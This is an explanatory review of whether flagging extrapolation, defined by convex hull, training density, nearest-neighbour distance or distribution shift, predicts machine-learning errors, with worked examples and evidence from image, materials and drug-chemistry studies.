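# Does detecting extrapolation help predict how well a model will perform?

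## What does it mean for a test input to require extrapolation?

In machine learning, extrapolation means making a prediction for an input that the training data do not cover. This often happens once a model is deployed, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a chemist proposes a molecule unlike any in the database. Many tools now try to flag such inputs, but whether a flag helps predict if the model's answer is right depends partly on what "cover" means.

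A *training set* is a collection of inputs, each paired with its correct answer, or *label*, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or a molecule with its measured energy. A learning algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels. Researchers then evaluate the model on *test inputs*, which they kept out of training. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, describe *generalisation* as the ability to give meaningful predictions for such new cases, and call a model overfitted if it can deal only with its own training data.

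The model works on numbers, so every input must be described by a list of numbers, called its *representation*. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a list of 3,072 numbers, and a neural network then computes other, often shorter lists in its inner layers. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Words such as "near", "far" and "inside" describe the positions of these points, and two photographs that are close together in one representation may be far apart in another.

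### Two forecasts

A *detector* is a function that scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it when the score passes a threshold. People hope to use detectors to make two kinds of forecast. An individual forecast predicts whether the model is right about one input, such as a photograph, while a group forecast predicts what share of the model's answers on a new dataset will be right.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a standard set of small photographs that a network had classified with 93.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. An engineer who has these figures and knows that a new batch is brighter by a factor of 3 can forecast the network's accuracy on the batch quite well, but can do little better than a coin toss at predicting whether the network will classify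 any single photograph correctly. Conversely, a score can rank answers from safest to riskiest without indicating how many are wrong.

### Four definitions of extrapolation

Machine-learning researchers now use at least four definitions of "extrapolation". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports in a footnote that a search of the machine-learning literature found no existing definition.

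**Outside the convex hull.** The convex hull of the training set is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions it is the area within a rubber band stretched around the points. A test point x lies inside if someone can find weights such that

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1.

If no such weights exist, x requires extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. It has the advantage of needing no threshold, but the drawback that nearly every test point requires extrapolation, they find, when the data has more than about a hundred dimensions.

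**Extrapolation can mean predicting in a region of low training density.** Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, find this definition plausible. They object to using the convex hull of the training data instead because it may contain many empty areas, especially when the features are correlated or numerous. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, measure the density around a test point by finding its nearest training points and dividing their number by the volume they occupy, with a correction for the size of the training set. Their measure is continuous, ranging from thinly sampled to well sampled points.

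Under one definition, a test input requires extrapolation when it is **far from the nearest training point**. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020), a paper on environmental maps, divides the distance to the nearest training point by the average distance between training points. In its illustration, these distances are 2.46 and 2.29, which gives an index of 1.07. An index of zero would mean the input is an exact copy of a training example. The index doesn't reflect how many other training examples are nearby, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that adds a separate count of local training points.

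**Drawn from another distribution.** A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data did, perhaps from another camera or another country. Unlike the hull, density and distance definitions, this one depends on the input's source rather than its position. That makes it hard to apply to a single input, because one from a different source can be very close to a training example. Guérin and colleagues describe how experimenters work around this by treating the held-out part of the original dataset as in-distribution and constructing or borrowing a second dataset to serve as OOD. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires the input to lie outside the *support* of the training distribution, roughly the set of inputs that distribution could produce.

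People confuse these meanings. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) uses the hull definition but warns that not every sample outside the hull should count as out-of-distribution.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a hospital records two blood measurements for each patient, each as a difference from a reference value, and wants to predict who has a certain disease. Its training set has six patients, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (10, 0) and (0, 10). Four are near the origin and two are far from it. The convex hull of these points is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

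Three new patients arrive. P, at (4, 4), and Q, at (−0.5, 0.5), come from the same population as the training patients. R, at (9, 0.5), comes from a second hospital that treats a different population. Here, "far" means more than 2 units from the nearest training patient, and "low density" means fewer than two training patients within 2 units.

| Does the patient require extrapolation? | P (4, 4) | Q (−0.5, 0.5) | R (9, 0.5) |
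|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull | no | yes | no |
| Low training density | yes (0 patients within 2 units) | no (4 patients) | yes (1 patient) |
| Far from the nearest training point | yes (4.24 units) | no (0.71 units) | no (1.12 units) |
| From another distribution | no | no | yes |

No two rows match. P lies inside the hull, since 0.2 × (0, 0) + 0.4 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10) = (4, 4), but it is in the empty middle of the triangle. Q lies just outside the hull, because no average of non-negative numbers gives −0.5, but four training patients are nearby. R is close to one isolated training patient, so the distance and density definitions classify it differently. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model may well do better on a point like Q, just outside the hull and close to known examples, than on a point like P, inside the hull where examples are sparse, although they still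 expect points outside to be harder in most practical cases.

The table's results depend on the thresholds chosen. With a cut-off of 5 units, P is no longer far from anything. Units matter too. If the first measurement is recorded in units ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold and R's distance to its nearest neighbour rises from 1.12 to about 10, while every result in the hull row stays the same. Meyer and Pebesma deal with this by putting all variables on a common scale and then weighting each by its importance to the trained model. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the size of density measures in chemistry and materials science likewise depends on the chosen representation.

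### Model scope

None of the four definitions mentions whether the model gets the answer right. Guérin and colleagues supply a separate concept for that. The *scope* of a model f is the set of inputs on which f is correct:

scope of f = { x : f(x) = the true answer for x }.

Inputs beyond it are out of model scope. A different model trained on the same data would probably have a different scope.

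In the hospital example, suppose the disease is present exactly when the two measurements add up to more than 5. Then the four training patients near the origin are healthy and the two distant ones are ill. One model draws a straight boundary halfway between the groups and predicts illness when the sum exceeds 6. A second model copies the label of the nearest training patient. Both models are right about all six training patients. The straight-boundary model is also right about P, Q and R, while the nearest-neighbour model is right about Q and R but wrong about P. P is ill, with a sum of 8, but the nearest training patient, at (1, 1), is healthy.

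The distance definition flags only P, which is the only one of these three patients that the nearest-neighbour model gets wrong. The straight-boundary model gets P right, so for that model the flag is a false alarm. It does miss every patient whose sum lies between 5 and 6, many of whom would fall well inside the hull. Similar contrasts appear outside toy examples. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites protein engineering experiments in which simple parametric models and deep networks differed substantially in how well they generalised far from their training data.

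### Three ways the data can change

Inputs can become unfamiliar for different reasons, and the reason affects whether unfamiliarity can help predict error. P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how often each label goes with a given input.

*Covariate shift* changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs sitting in front of grass and then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but the model may not produce it. Guérin's brightened photographs are another example of covariate shift.

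In *new-class shift*, the model receives inputs whose correct label it cannot give. For example, a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" might be shown a picture of a fox. Any answer it gives is wrong, so only for inputs of this kind is detecting that the input is unfamiliar the same task as detecting an error.

A *changed labelling rule* alters the correct answer for the same input. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in loan policy. After such a change, a bank may refuse an application identical to one it would have approved before. If the mix of applicants stays the same, a detector that examines only inputs cannot detect the change, even if many of the model's answers are now wrong.

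Papers use these names inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" for the arrival of new classes, while the credit-scoring paper and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) use it for a changed relationship between input and label. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), put new classes under "feature shift", which they treat as another name for covariate shift.

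### How researchers score a detector

To score a detector, we first decide which cases it should flag, called the *positive* cases. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive. *Recall* is the share of positive cases that the detector flags.

Suppose a detector checks ten photographs, four of them from an unfamiliar source, and flags exactly those four. If "positive" means unfamiliar, precision and recall are both 4/4. Now suppose the model misclassifies three of the ten photographs, two that were flagged and one that wasn't. If "positive" means wrong, precision is 2/4, because two of the flagged photographs were classified correctly, and recall is 2/3, because one error wasn't flagged. According to Guérin and colleagues, low precision makes a system less available, because it discards correct answers, and low recall makes it less safe.

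Precision and recall depend on the threshold, but *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how the scores rank the cases. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong answers, which are the positive cases here, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 to three right answers. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

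Valdenegro-Toro calls AUROC the most common metric in OOD detection, where "positive" means out-of-distribution. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on that task can have a different AUROC on *failure prediction*, which means forecasting whether the model's answer to a given input is wrong. AUROC alone also can't forecast the model's accuracy on a group of inputs. If every right answer in the example were duplicated a hundred times, along with its score, the AUROC would stay at 5/6 while the model's accuracy would rise from 60% to above 99%.

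### Why people expected detection to forecast performance

Balestriero and colleagues dispute what they describe as a commonly agreed adage, that an algorithm performs worse as it passes from interpolation to extrapolation. The adage is still taught. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes define extrapolation as "basically guessing", a situation in which "failure is almost guaranteed". They illustrate this with a model trained on a sine wave between −π and π. The model's curve follows the wave within that range but drifts away from it outside, where the model's estimate of its own uncertainty also grows.

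Belief in the adage extends beyond textbooks to scientists who use machine learning to simulate atoms. Zeni and colleagues found that when a model gave accurate results for a structure outside its database, these researchers often concluded that the training points must somehow have "covered" the new structure. That reasoning assumes that coverage and accuracy are linked, so it can't test whether they are. The adage also has some direct experimental support. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, cite 2020 work by Webb and colleagues on visual analogy puzzles, in which neural networks' ability to extrapolate tended to degrade with distance from the convex hull.

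A reasonable argument for the adage is that training data constrain a model only in the region they cover. Outside that region the true answer could be anything, and *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* describes the problem as ill-posed without assumptions about how the new region relates to the old one. But every model makes assumptions. A straight line fitted to data that truly follow a straight line stays right at any distance, while the sine-wave model fails because nothing in its construction makes its curve periodic. The argument shows that the data alone cannot guarantee a correct answer far away, which is weaker than the adage's claim that the answer will be wrong.

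### An unrelated "interpolation regime"

In much of deep learning theory, a model is in the "interpolation regime" when its training error is zero, so that its curve passes through every training point. Balestriero and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with interpolation in the geometric sense, which concerns where new inputs lie rather than how closely the model fits its training data. A network can have zero training error even when every test image falls outside the hull of its training set. A network that fits its training data this closely need not generalise either. Yousefzadeh and Mollick recall experiments in which image classifiers reached almost zero training error on randomly assigned labels and then did no better than random guessing on test images.

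## Does lying outside the convex hull of the training data predict error?

An input is either inside or outside the convex hull, with no threshold to choose, so this is the easiest of the four definitions to test. With more than a few dozen features, nearly all test inputs lie outside the hull, whether the model gets them right or wrong, so being outside can't predict error. With only a handful of features, some test inputs lie inside and others outside. Models make more errors on the ones outside, but the difference is modest in the studies that measured it.

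### Testing whether a point is inside

We can check whether a point lies in the hull without constructing the hull. Barbiero and colleagues note that finding the hull's faces is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for large datasets, but that checking a single point is much easier. The check is a *linear programme*, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Here the numbers are the weights α₁ to αₙ in the definition of the hull.

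Linear programmes usually minimise a function subject to constraints, but here that function is set to zero because only the existence of a solution matters. The test point is inside the hull if the solver finds a solution, and outside if it proves that none exists.

The hospital example has six unknown weights and three equations, one for each blood measurement and one for the sum of the weights. For patient P, at (4, 4), the equations are α₂ + α₄ + 10α₅ = 4, α₃ + α₄ + 10α₆ = 4, and α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + α₅ + α₆ = 1, and the solver would find a solution. For patient Q, the right side of the first equation is −0.5, so no non-negative weights can satisfy it. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so each test image requires 3,073 equations in 50,000 unknowns.

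A similar calculation measures how far a point lies outside the hull. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, searches for the weighted average of training points closest to the test point. For Q this is (0, 0.5), which differs from Q only in the first measurement, so Q is 0.5 units outside the hull.

### Why almost everything is outside in high dimensions

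Suppose a dataset has 100 independent features, and a new input has a 95% chance of falling between the lowest and highest training values on each. The chance of it falling within all 100 ranges is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even an input within every range can still lie outside the hull. For example, a patient at (9, 9) would be within the range of both blood measurements but far outside the triangle.

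Balestriero and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points that fall independently and uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies inside the hull of N earlier points goes to zero if N is below

2^(d/2) / d.

This comes to about 51 points for d = 20, about 671,000 for d = 50, and about 10¹³ for d = 100.

These figures are lower bounds, and at moderate dimensions they are much too low. In simulations with a seven-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, Balestriero and colleagues needed about 250 points to give a new point an even chance of landing inside their convex hull, while the formula gives fewer than two. They also state that the chance goes to one when N is above the threshold, but the formula is unsuitable for deciding how much data to collect.

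Real data are not scattered through a ball. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and researchers often suppose that photographs lie on a thin curved surface, or *manifold*, that a few numbers could describe. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether this kind of structure keeps new points inside the convex hull of the training data, using three kinds of artificial data. The first was a Gaussian cloud that filled the whole space, the second lay along a one-dimensional curve that wound through the space, and the third was a Gaussian cloud within a flat four-dimensional subspace. The number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding space for the first two, but did not change for the third.

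Whether a new point falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data. For example, a single number, the angle, locates any point on a circle, but the smallest flat space that holds the circle is a two-dimensional plane. No point on the circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so even after a million training points, every new point on the circle would lie outside their hull.

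The same thing happens with images. Balestriero and colleagues took central patches of various sizes from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger photographs). They also shrank whole images to a few blurred pixels. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels grew, and became negligible well before the pixel count reached that of the full image.

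Test images might be more likely to fall inside the training hull when they are represented by a neural network's inner layers. One test of this used ResNet-18, a common image classifier whose last inner layer represents each image as 512 numbers, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images inside the training hull.

| Representation | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
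|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 with random, untrained weights | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| Random linear projection of the pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |

The share inside the hull is nearly the same for the trained and untrained networks. An untrained network has learned nothing about photographs, so this share seems to depend on how many features the researchers kept rather than on how useful those features are.

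Two-dimensional plots can make points outside the convex hull look as if they were inside it. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the others, and plotted them in two dimensions with eight popular visualisation methods. Many corners then appeared to be surrounded by others.

### A flag that nearly always fires

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the convex hull is no guide to how well a model generalises, because successful models work almost entirely outside it. They did not compare error rates inside and outside the hull.

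The *entropy* of a yes-or-no event measures, in bits, how uncertain it is. An event with probability p has entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The *mutual information* between two events is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It can't exceed the entropy of either event. A hull flag that fires on 99.9% of inputs has an entropy of about 0.011 bits, so it can supply at most 0.011 bits about whether the model is wrong. For a model that errs 10% of the time, the uncertainty to be removed is 0.47 bits. The flag could remove about 2% of it at best.

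With 10,000 test images and 1,000 errors, such a flag would leave only ten images unflagged. The error rate among flagged images would be 10.01% if the model is right about all ten and 9.91% if it is wrong about all ten. Both are close to the 10% we would forecast from the overall error rate alone. In the first case, the AUROC for failure prediction is 0.5006, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Yousefzadeh found every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image outside the hull, so on those datasets the flag is the same for every image and gives no information about which ones the model gets wrong.

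This bound applies only to the yes-or-no flag. Distance from the hull could carry more information, because it varies between images even when all of them are outside. The bound is also an average over all inputs, so being inside the hull might still predict lower error for the rare inputs that are.

### Accurate predictions outside the hull

Images might be a special case. In simulations of atoms, for example, physical laws restrict which arrangements occur. Zeni and colleagues studied machine-learning potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. These models describe each atom's surroundings with a long list of numbers. Zeni and colleagues compressed these lists into *principal components*, the directions in which the data vary most, and ran the linear-programming test with more and more components.

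The study used three datasets. The first had liquid water as training data and 54 phases of ice as test data. The second covered six elements, including copper and silicon, with a random tenth held out for testing. The third followed a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures. With two components, all the test points were inside the hull. By 10 to 20 components almost none were, even for the gold cluster, which never rearranged itself during the runs. Copper, nickel, germanium and silicon still had a noticeable share inside, but those points were exact copies of atomic surroundings in the training set.

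The share of test structures inside the hull could only fall as more components were included. A linear projection preserves weighted averages, so a point inside the full hull stays inside after projection onto fewer components, but a point outside the full hull may land inside the projected one. Researchers who plotted two components and concluded that the training data "covered" their test structures were therefore using the view most likely to give that impression.

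Zeni and colleagues then trained a linear model on the six-element and gold data and tracked its error as they added components. The model was most accurate only when most test points were outside the hull. Adding components gave it more information about each atom and also put more test points outside the hull, so error fell as extrapolation, in the hull sense, became more common. They write that hull membership "yields no information on the test accuracy" of a high-dimensional potential, and propose the density of nearby training points as a better guide.

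Grasselli and colleagues still take the older view in their review. They associate predictions outside the hull with greater uncertainty and lower accuracy, but add that most points fall outside it when there are many dimensions.

### Distance and direction

Yousefzadeh had found before Balestriero and colleagues that every test image lies outside the hull, but concluded that the useful questions are how far outside and in which direction. In CIFAR-10, the distances range from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, with an average of 10%. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of all the images, the test images were still outside the hull, but orders of magnitude farther away. Distance therefore easily separates real photographs from shuffled ones, which a yes-or-no test of hull membership can't do.

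The direction from a test photograph to the hull also matters. Moving the photograph to the nearest point of the hull changes the object in it, such as the animal, rather than adding faint noise across the frame. Yousefzadeh takes this as a sign that the extrapolation is meaningful and moderate in size.

None of that shows that distance from the hull predicts errors, and some of Yousefzadeh's later results suggest otherwise. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull in pixel space. The moved images count as interpolation because they are weighted averages of training images. A network that classified more than 90% of the original test images correctly had only 33% accuracy on the moved ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, since blending training photographs damages the picture, but it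 shows that an image on the hull can be much harder for a network to classify than the original image outside it.

In the network's 64-dimensional feature space, the same move did not change accuracy. All the test images were still outside the hull there, but most were close to it and far from the network's *decision boundaries*, the surfaces where its answer switches from one class to another. About 22% were closer to a boundary than to the hull. One of these, an image of a bird between parallel wires, was 2.14 units from the hull and 0.37 from a boundary. After Yousefzadeh erased the wires, the image was 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from a boundary.

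Yousefzadeh proposes the difference between the two distances as a measure of ambiguity. The measure is plausible, and many of the images it picks out were also ambiguous to people in earlier experiments. But one of the two distances, the distance to a decision boundary, is closely related to the model's own confidence, and the paper gives no error rates for the images the measure picks out. So we can't tell how much the hull helps predict error.

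Adversarial images, which someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, give a reason to doubt that distance from the hull contributes much to predicting error. Yousefzadeh found that standard methods for making these images move them towards the hull in feature space. One test image was 0.85 units from the hull before the alteration and 0.64 after it, when the network misclassified it as an aeroplane. Judged by distance from the hull alone, the altered image would seem less likely to be misclassified. The warning sign was its distance to the nearest decision boundary, which was only 0.0001.

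### When the hull does divide the test set

Tables of patients or loan applicants have far fewer features than photographs, and the flag varies across their test cases. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* reports that 52% of test cases were outside the hull in a census dataset on income and 54% in a financial dataset with 23 features. The share was about 15% in health records of veterans with HIV, which also had 23 features but more than 800,000 training records. The number of features alone therefore doesn't determine how many cases fall outside the hull. At 15%, the flag's entropy is 0.61 bits, so the earlier argument no longer rules out using it to predict error.

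One of the veterans had a kidney filtration rate of 5 (below 60 indicates kidney disease), while the nearest point in the hull had a rate of 88. A doctor would want to know about this difference, but the paper does not check whether models were less accurate for such patients, and it says a model might be right or wrong about this one.

Barbiero and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 109 datasets and compared their performance inside and outside the convex hull of the training data. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

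| Classifier | Average F1 inside the hull | Average F1 outside |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three classifiers scored lower outside the hull than inside it, by 0.04 to 0.09. But scores also differed between classifiers by up to 0.06, both inside and outside the hull, and a random forest outside the hull scored as well as logistic regression inside it. Barbiero and colleagues also fitted formulas to predict a classifier's F1 from general properties of the dataset. These formulas explained less of the variation in scores outside the hull for all three classifiers. With logistic regression, for example, the formula explained 68% of the variation inside the hull and 47% outside.

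*Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) uses only five inputs to predict the heat flow at which boiling water stops cooling a surface properly, an important limit in nuclear reactors. Of 2,458 test points, 2,307 were inside the training hull and 151 outside. An ensemble of neural networks had an average error of 7.7% inside and 11.6% outside. It missed the true value by more than 10% on 25.5% of the inside points and 34.9% of the outside ones, so most individual predictions were within 10% in both groups.

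If an engineer used the hull flag to catch those larger misses, about 65% of the flagged predictions would be false alarms, and the flag would catch only about 8% of the misses because most of them occurred inside the hull. The flag does vary here, with an entropy of about 0.33 bits, but it is a poor predictor of large misses because its mutual information with them is only about 0.002 bits.

One reason for weak results like this is that checking whether a point lies outside the hull ignores the direction in which it departs from the data. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) compares predictions at two points outside the hull of a 13-point dataset. At one, the correlated variables had roughly the same relationship as in the data, and the estimated variance of the prediction was 5.3, lower than the 7.4 at one of the points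 inside the hull. At the other, the variables did not follow that relationship, and the estimated variance was 1,689.

### Hulls around reliable predictions

The most encouraging results come from materials science, but with a different kind of hull. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (Askenazi, Lazar and Grinberg, 2023) drew the hull around materials that a model had already predicted accurately, rather than around all the training data. It used the five most important features or components, the maximum the software could handle.

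They first tried enclosing the 5% of materials with the lowest errors. This failed on the dataset they show, because many badly predicted materials were inside the hull too. They then searched for a better hull by removing materials in small batches, with a score that rewarded each material inside the hull but imposed an exponentially growing penalty for errors above a tolerance. They built the hulls from 80% of each of six datasets and checked them on the remaining 20%.

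In five of the six datasets, essentially all the large errors on held-out materials were for materials outside the hull. Many materials outside the hull were still predicted well, so being outside didn't make a large error likely. The exception was the band gap (an electronic property) of perovskites, a family of crystals. Askenazi and colleagues suspect that this property depends on features missing from the data. If so, no region defined by the available features could separate good predictions from bad ones.

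This is good evidence that errors cluster in feature space, but weak evidence about extrapolation. The model's training data extended well beyond the hull, so a material outside the hull could still resemble the training examples. The hull worked because Askenazi and colleagues used known errors to draw it. They got a similar result by using chemical criteria instead of a hull. When they kept only perovskite compositions with balanced charges and atoms of compatible sizes, the largest error in the spacing of atoms fell from 1.05 to 0.11 ångströms.

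### Where the hull remains useful

The hull is most useful when there are few features and someone wants to know whether the data can be used to answer a question. *Everything all at once* (2025) applies it to studies of how people's health would change if their exposure to several pollutants changed. Some of the imagined combinations of exposures never occur in the data. The paper describes a score for how much of an imagined change lies outside the hull, which is the distance from the new point to the hull divided by the length of the change. If the hospital's patient at (1, 1) had a first measurement 2 units lower, the new point (−1, 1) would be 1 unit outside the hull, for a score of 1/2. A researcher can then shrink the change until it stays within the hull.

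The convex hull can also limit where an optimiser searches. When a computer looks for the input with the best predicted outcome, such as the cheapest recipe that meets a quality target, it tends to find places where the model's predictions are too optimistic. Requiring the answer to stay inside the hull blocks many of these. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces this use back to 1994. Optimisation software handles the requirement well because it consists of linear constraints, although these take a lot of computation when the training set is large. Excluding a point where the model is accurate also does less harm here than in failure prediction, since the optimiser can usually find another good answer inside the hull. But with many features the restriction rules out too much, so the paper considers an enlarged hull that allows points somewhat beyond the original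 boundary.

For a model with a few inputs, the hull test is still easy to run and useful, especially if it shows which features are out of range and by how much, as with the veteran's kidney results. But it can't establish that predictions inside the hull are reliable, because some of those points may be in regions with no training data, as patient P is.

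## Does distance from the training data predict error?

Even when every test input lies outside the convex hull of the training data, some inputs are much closer to that data than others. In chemistry, materials science and mapping, models usually make larger errors on average as distance from the training data grows. Distance predicts the error on a single input much less reliably, and whether it predicts error at all depends on the representation we measure it in.

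### An upper limit on error

Let y be the true function, which gives the correct answer for every input, and suppose its output changes by at most L_y per unit of distance. Suppose the output of the model f changes by at most L_f per unit. Let x be a test input and t its nearest training point, at distance d. The gap between f(x) and y(x) can't exceed the sum of three smaller gaps:

|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(t)| + |f(t) − y(t)| + |y(t) − y(x)|.

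The first gap is at most L_f × d and the last is at most L_y × d. The middle one is the model's error at the training point. So

error at x ≤ error at t + (L_f + L_y) × d.

Suppose a model predicts air temperature from altitude. The true temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre, the predicted temperature falls by 6 °C per kilometre, and the model is off by 0.5 °C at the highest weather station in its training data. Adding the two rates gives an upper bound on the error of 0.5 + (6 + 6.5) × 0.1 = 1.75 °C at 0.1 km above that station, and 25.5 °C at 2 km above it. The actual error at 2 km is at most 1.5 °C, because the gap between the two temperatures changes by only 0.5 °C per kilometre.

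The limit is so much higher than the actual error because it must cover the worst case, in which the prediction rises while the true temperature falls. A low limit can therefore reassure us about a nearby input, but the model may still be accurate on a distant input with a high limit.

Even the reassurance requires knowing L_y, and we rarely know how fast the true answer changes where we have no data. In classification, L_y may not exist. In the hospital example, patients whose measurements add up to 4.99 and 5.01 are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of the disease threshold.

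Clark uses a similar idea in drug chemistry without needing L_y. The method takes the model's error at the closest training molecule and adjusts it for distance, which gives an estimate of the uncertainty rather than a guaranteed limit.

### Leverage in linear regression

In linear regression we can calculate exactly how uncertainty grows with distance, as long as the true relationship is linear and the measurement noise is equally large everywhere. For a straight line fitted to n training points x₁ to xₙ with mean m, the *leverage* of a new point x is

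h = 1/n + (x − m)² / [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²].

If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the error in predicting a new measurement at x has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + h).

With training points at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3 and the sum in the denominator is 10. At x = 3, the leverage h is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the error is 1.10σ. At x = 9, h is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 2.19σ. Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data rather than from the nearest point. With several variables, it also depends on direction, which is why the two points outside the hull of the 13-point dataset had such different estimated variances.

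Leverage predicts the typical size of an error, but an individual error can be small at a distant point or large at a near one. If the noise is normally distributed, predictions miss by more than σ about 36% of the time at x = 3 and 65% of the time at x = 9. If half of the test inputs are at each point, using distance to predict which errors exceed σ gives an AUROC of only about 0.64, averaged over many repetitions, even though the formula for the uncertainty is exactly right.

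If the true relationship is curved, the formula no longer describes the error. Other models may not have prediction intervals that widen away from the data. Meyer and Pebesma plot a linear regression, whose intervals do widen, next to a random forest (an average of many decision trees), whose intervals stay equally wide outside the data range even though its predictions become highly unreliable there.

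### Molecules

Drug chemists have been testing whether distance predicts error for longer than most researchers. They train models to predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure, an approach called QSAR (quantitative structure–activity relationships). They trust a model only within its applicability domain. They usually describe a molecule by a *fingerprint*, a list of the small fragments it contains. The *Tanimoto similarity* of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one molecule has 40 fragments, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The Tanimoto distance is one minus the similarity.

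Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004), in *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, tried several ways to forecast prediction accuracy on 20 sets of activity data. The two useful measures were a molecule's similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules whose similarity to it exceeded a chosen cut-off. Models were most accurate for molecules that scored highest on either measure.

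Newer models show the same pattern. *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* predicts how strongly compounds block thrombin, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. *ToxLens* (2026) predicts several kinds of toxicity, including whether a molecule binds to the oestrogen receptor. Both papers sort test molecules into quarters by similarity to the nearest training molecule. The thrombin paper measures performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the true values. ToxLens uses AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks molecules that bind above those that don't.

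| Similarity to the training set | Thrombin model, R² | ToxLens on oestrogen-receptor binding, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Second quarter | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Third quarter | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Highest quarter | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The thrombin paper also uses a distance cutoff, set at the average nearest-neighbour distance in the training data plus three standard deviations. R² was 0.60 for the 962 test compounds within the cutoff and about zero for the 76 beyond it. This contrast may overstate the difference in error, because a small group with little variation in its true values can have a low R² even if the errors are modest.

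The oestrogen-receptor results are among the clearer ones for *ToxLens*. Averaged over all kinds of toxicity, its AUROC rose from 0.77 in the lowest quarter of similarity to 0.86 in the highest. Performance on the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations, varied only modestly with similarity. The paper warns against treating similarity as a "deterministic reliability rule for each molecule". *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) uses the logarithm of Tanimoto similarity as an uncertainty score, but likewise only as a relative measure, not as an estimate of the size of the error.

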